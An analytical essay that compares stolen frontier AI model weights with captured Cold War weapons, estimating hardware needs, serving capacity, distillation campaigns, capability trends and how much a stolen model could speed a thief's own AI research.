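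The holder can round each parameter to half a byte, which reduces the number of chips needed to four but makes the model somewhat worse. At two bytes per parameter, the number rises to fifteen. The leading developers don't publish the sizes of their models. A model of five trillion parameters would need several linked servers.

None of this is expensive for a government. *Huawei Horinger*, a data page from the AI research group Epoch AI, puts the cost of one Chinese data centre at $6.4 billion for computing power equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $79,000 per H100 equivalent. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 and mainly adds memory, so eight H200s at a similar rate would cost roughly $630,000.

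Getting the most out of a model takes much more computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's offhand estimate that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public uses. If the most impressive results depend on running thousands of copies for days, someone with eight chips could get only a small part of what the developer gets from the same model.

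### What have outsiders done with published weights?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has what a thief would have, and usually also the settings, the token list and some documentation from the developer. Results with open-weight models may therefore make stolen weights look somewhat easier to use than they would be.

The closest case to a theft is the leak of Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online. Within another week or so the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released llama.cpp, free software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. The Soviet engineers took eleven months from receiving their order to firing their first guided shot. But Meta had published LLaMA's design, so Gerganov did not have to work out the layout from the file.

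Running a model is easier than training one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that works through problems step by step before answering. It also tested how well smaller models could learn from R1's answers, a method called distillation. DeepSeek trained an existing open-weight model of 32 billion parameters on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had helped to produce. The smaller model then solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by trial and error, the kind of training that had made R1 strong, it solved 47 percent.

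Outsiders have done this with very little computing. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained another 32-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 problems with worked reasoning from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, and the result beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on some contest mathematics. That figure leaves out most of the work, because the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained the underlying model on an enormous amount of text and published the weights. The imitation worked only because of that earlier training, much as engineers could copy the Sidewinder quickly because they had already spent three years on the K-8.

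DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data or code. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild them. By May 2025 its team had matched one of DeepSeek's small distilled models by having R1 write new reasoning examples, but they had not worked out how DeepSeek made its model.

Some of the training data does survive in the weights. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that one of Meta's models had memorized a few books almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel, but not most of the books tested. Someone with the weights could learn from such fragments that a particular book was in the data, but not how the developer chose, cleaned and ordered the rest. The developer's failed experiments left no recognizable trace in the weights, just as the seekers that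 China Lake had rejected left none in the Sidewinder.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove the developer's safeguards. A company that offers a model over the internet can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do either with a copy on someone else's machines. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) raises this concern about published models, and it applies equally to stolen ones. The article also reports that researchers think open-weight models are helping China close the gap with the United States.

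### Trade secrets and distillation

The best-known criminal case concerns documents, not weights. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Such documents are the equivalent of whatever Stig Wennerström passed on about the Sidewinder, and may contain information that the missile or the weights alone don't provide.

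Distillation from closed models is far more common. The imitator sends questions to a company's model, collects the answers and trains another model on them. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this on a large scale. Just Security puts the numbers at more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges with Claude. If an average exchange produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion. That is about a thousandth of what developers now use to train a large model from scratch, so the three companies must have used the answers to add to models they had already built.

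On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, published a joint advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The advisory added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and listed which American models each company had targeted since late 2024, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' conclusion that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

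That seems too strong. Several of the six publish large models, and building one takes a great deal of training beyond 16 billion tokens of answers. The Chinese embassy rejected a similar American accusation in April as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. But its denial doesn't address the number of accounts, which a company can count.

These campaigns are also weak evidence that the companies did not have the weights. With the weights, they could have asked as many questions as their chips allowed, without the risk of losing accounts. They could also have recorded the model's probabilities for every possible next token, and a smaller model learns more from those than from the chosen words. However, an intelligence service might have the weights and not share them with companies.

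Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation. A test of this may be under way. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how the American government and AI companies moved in November to block distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips. Parekh puts the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six. Because the three restrictions came together, it will be hard to tell which mattered.

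### The missile

Like the Sidewinder's front section, which contained everything between the glass dome and the fins, a weights file contains nearly everything needed to get from one token to the next. Both also work with equipment their makers never intended. Soviet engineers hung their copy on a MiG, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. However, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. Moving an American model onto Huawei chips would be harder than adding a rail and some wiring to a MiG, but it would only have to be done once.

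Stolen weights have two advantages over the captured missile. They don't arrive in 2,000 damaged pieces, and they can be used repeatedly. A pilot could fire the missile only once, if it still worked, while the holder of a model can run it all day on every suitable chip available.

Stolen weights are more useful for getting answers than for learning how the model was built. Engineers can learn much less from them than from a Sidewinder, which they could take apart to work out how it steered. Researchers can measure every number in a model and still can't, in general, explain why it gives a particular answer. They are making progress, but nobody can yet work out a training method from a trillion numbers.

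Like the K-13's users, the holder would also face opponents who know the original. A developer that knows someone has stolen its model can search its own copy for inputs that mislead the model, then use them against the stolen copy. The holder can retrain the model to remove such weaknesses, but first has to find them.

### The bomber

Like the B-29, a popular AI service needs a large system around it, with data centres, power supplies, networks and people on call.

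Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia gives an idea of the scale. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling towers to estimate how much power the buildings could draw, and sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips were in operation, plus 8,000 of an older type.

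A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen of them have about two terabytes, enough for the trillion-parameter model and a terabyte of conversations. The site could therefore hold

105,000 / 16 ≈ 6,600 copies.

If each copy handled 50 conversations at a time, the site could serve about 330,000 people at once. If each person used it for ten minutes a day and usage were spread evenly around the clock, it could serve nearly 50 million people a day. The true number could easily be several times lower, because demand has peaks and AI agents that work for hours use far more capacity than people asking short questions. The site is one of China's largest AI data centres, yet it would serve only a small part of the country.

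Most of the uses that worry governments are much smaller, because a thief doesn't have to serve the public. An intelligence service that wanted 1,000 agents working day and night would need 20 of those copies, or 320 chips, about 0.3 percent of the site. Building an air force around the Tu-4, by contrast, took a national effort.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the Soviet Union had to build its bomber part by part, whereas a company that already offers its own model can load a different one onto the same general-purpose machines in its data centre. The bomber is therefore a good comparison for the cost of using weights on a national scale, but not for the difficulty of copying them.

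### The engine

When Vladimir Klimov's engineers copied the Nene engine, the hard part was the turbine alloy. AI chips pose a similar problem, because engineers can inspect other people's chips but have difficulty making them.

China has plenty of energy for data centres, but Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in performance and efficiency to American export controls. They estimate that Horinger has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their 90 percent range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity if the figure for Colossus 2 is right. Only two other Chinese sites in their search seemed likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

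Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei's products to improve substantially by 2030 but think the company is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia. Huawei is currently most short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked next to an accelerator. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period.

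Under these projections, smuggling would not be enough either. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would have eleven times as much in total, which would match Nvidia's supply. But Nvidia would still get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, so Huawei's output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

But the engine comparison fits a thief less well than a chip maker. Klimov's alloy was part of the engine he was copying, and his bureau could not produce one without it. Weights contain no chips, so whoever holds them only needs access to chips, no matter who made them. Chinese companies already rent chips abroad, equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site citing the South China Morning Post. That is twelve times the capacity of Horinger, and ServerNews forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027.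 The November restrictions may stop that growth. Running stolen weights on rented machines is also risky, because the machines' owner may answer to the country the weights were stolen from.

So the shortage of chips hardly limits a government that wants to run a stolen model for its own purposes. It limits how many people can use the model and, most of all, training. Eight chips can run the trillion-parameter model in the example, but training a similar model takes many thousands of chips running for months.

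### How fast does a frozen copy age?

The Soviet government ordered the K-13 into production 16 months after the battle over Wenzhou Bay, when the AIM-9B was still a current weapon. A stolen AI model would be badly out of date after 16 months.

METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon": the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report from November, find that the horizon on mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. Over t months it therefore grows by a factor of

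2^(t / 3.6).

Sixteen months is about 4.4 doublings, or a factor of roughly 22. The best public models now manage tasks of up to about 27 hours. If the trend continued for 16 months, new models would manage tasks of almost 600 hours, or about 15 working weeks, while a copy stolen today would still be at 27 hours. At 41 months, when the Soviet air force accepted the R-3S, the formula gives a factor of about 2,700, but that extrapolation is too long to be reliable.

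The doubling time is much more certain than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, though a 10 percent change in either direction would put growth over 16 months anywhere from about 16-fold to 31-fold. One plausible kind of error would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

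Task length is also only one measure, and a model with 22 times the horizon is not 22 times as useful. Progress is slower where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A stolen model may therefore go out of date more slowly for work that depends on judgement.

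A copy doesn't itself get worse over time. The K-13 lost value largely because its opponents changed, as American fighters got a Sidewinder that could attack from the front. A stolen model used for hacking would lose value in the same way, because defenders with newer models would find and fix the flaws it relied on. But one used to design materials or write ordinary software would keep working just as well. The holder could also improve a stolen model with extra training and better tools, so at worst it would stay as capable as when it was stolen.

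The same formula gives a rough price for the theft. Suppose free open-weight models are nine months behind the best closed ones, which is Parekh's figure for the American lead. Stolen weights are then ahead of a free download by

2^(9 / 3.6) ≈ 5.7 times

in task length. At three months the advantage is only 1.8 times. Either way, if the trend holds and developers keep publishing, a free model catches up with the stolen one after the same number of months. Someone who steals a model that its developer hasn't released yet gets a longer lead, because, as Mowshowitz points out, the companies' internal models are stronger than the public ones. Nobody in 1958 was giving away missiles that were nine months behind the Sidewinder.

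### A missile cannot design missiles

Soviet engineers could inspect the captured Sidewinder when designing its successors, but the missile could not do any of the design work. A stolen AI model could help the thief develop later models, because it can write code, run experiments and analyse the results.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence about how much this helps. METR's team had access to Anthropic's internal data on its models, training and staff for eleven weeks, and held about fifteen interviews. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

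Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the figures behind this. The central estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The extra speed is 0.9 of the old rate, so AI would account for 0.72 of it and everything else for 0.18. Without AI's help, Anthropic would be working at 1.18 times its old rate, and AI speeds that up by

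1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6 times.

METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. By the same calculation, that puts AI's contribution at about 1.3 times. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. He still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

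A thief could not expect the same gain just by loading the model. Anthropic's researchers know which experiments are worth running, and they can give the model years of results to start from. Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing it as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic may have been overcautious, but it knows what the evidence was, and it evidently thinks its rivals would benefit from know-how that is not in the weights.

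Research also needs chips, both to run the model and to carry out the experiments it suggests. A common way to describe this is

research speed = Lᵃ × E¹⁻ᵃ,

where L is the amount of research labour, E is the computing power for experiments, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much labour matters. If AI does all the labour, L also depends on the number of chips. A laboratory with a fourteenth of the chips, which is Horinger's share of Colossus 2, then has a fourteenth of both, and its research runs at a fourteenth of the speed whatever the value of a. Human researchers would soften this, and so would the fact that a thief with no customers could put every chip into research. American companies use many of theirs to serve the public.

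In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that Anthropic has had roughly a twofold speed-up from extra labour without running short of computing power for experiments. He thinks this rules out the most pessimistic views of how much chips limit progress. But he still finds it plausible that the shortage will be felt somewhat later, and he notes that some improvements may appear only when developers train at a larger scale. Both possibilities would hurt a thief in a country short of chips more than they would hurt Anthropic.

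Current models are not yet independent researchers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two leading public models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A stolen model of this generation would help a capable laboratory much more than a weak one, as the captured Sidewinder did.

That could change quickly. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI that improves itself without human help less than a year away. If that extrapolation holds, a model stolen at that point could work out some of its developer's secrets, as long as the thief had the chips to run the experiments. It would still have to compete with the developer's newer models, which would do the same research on more chips.
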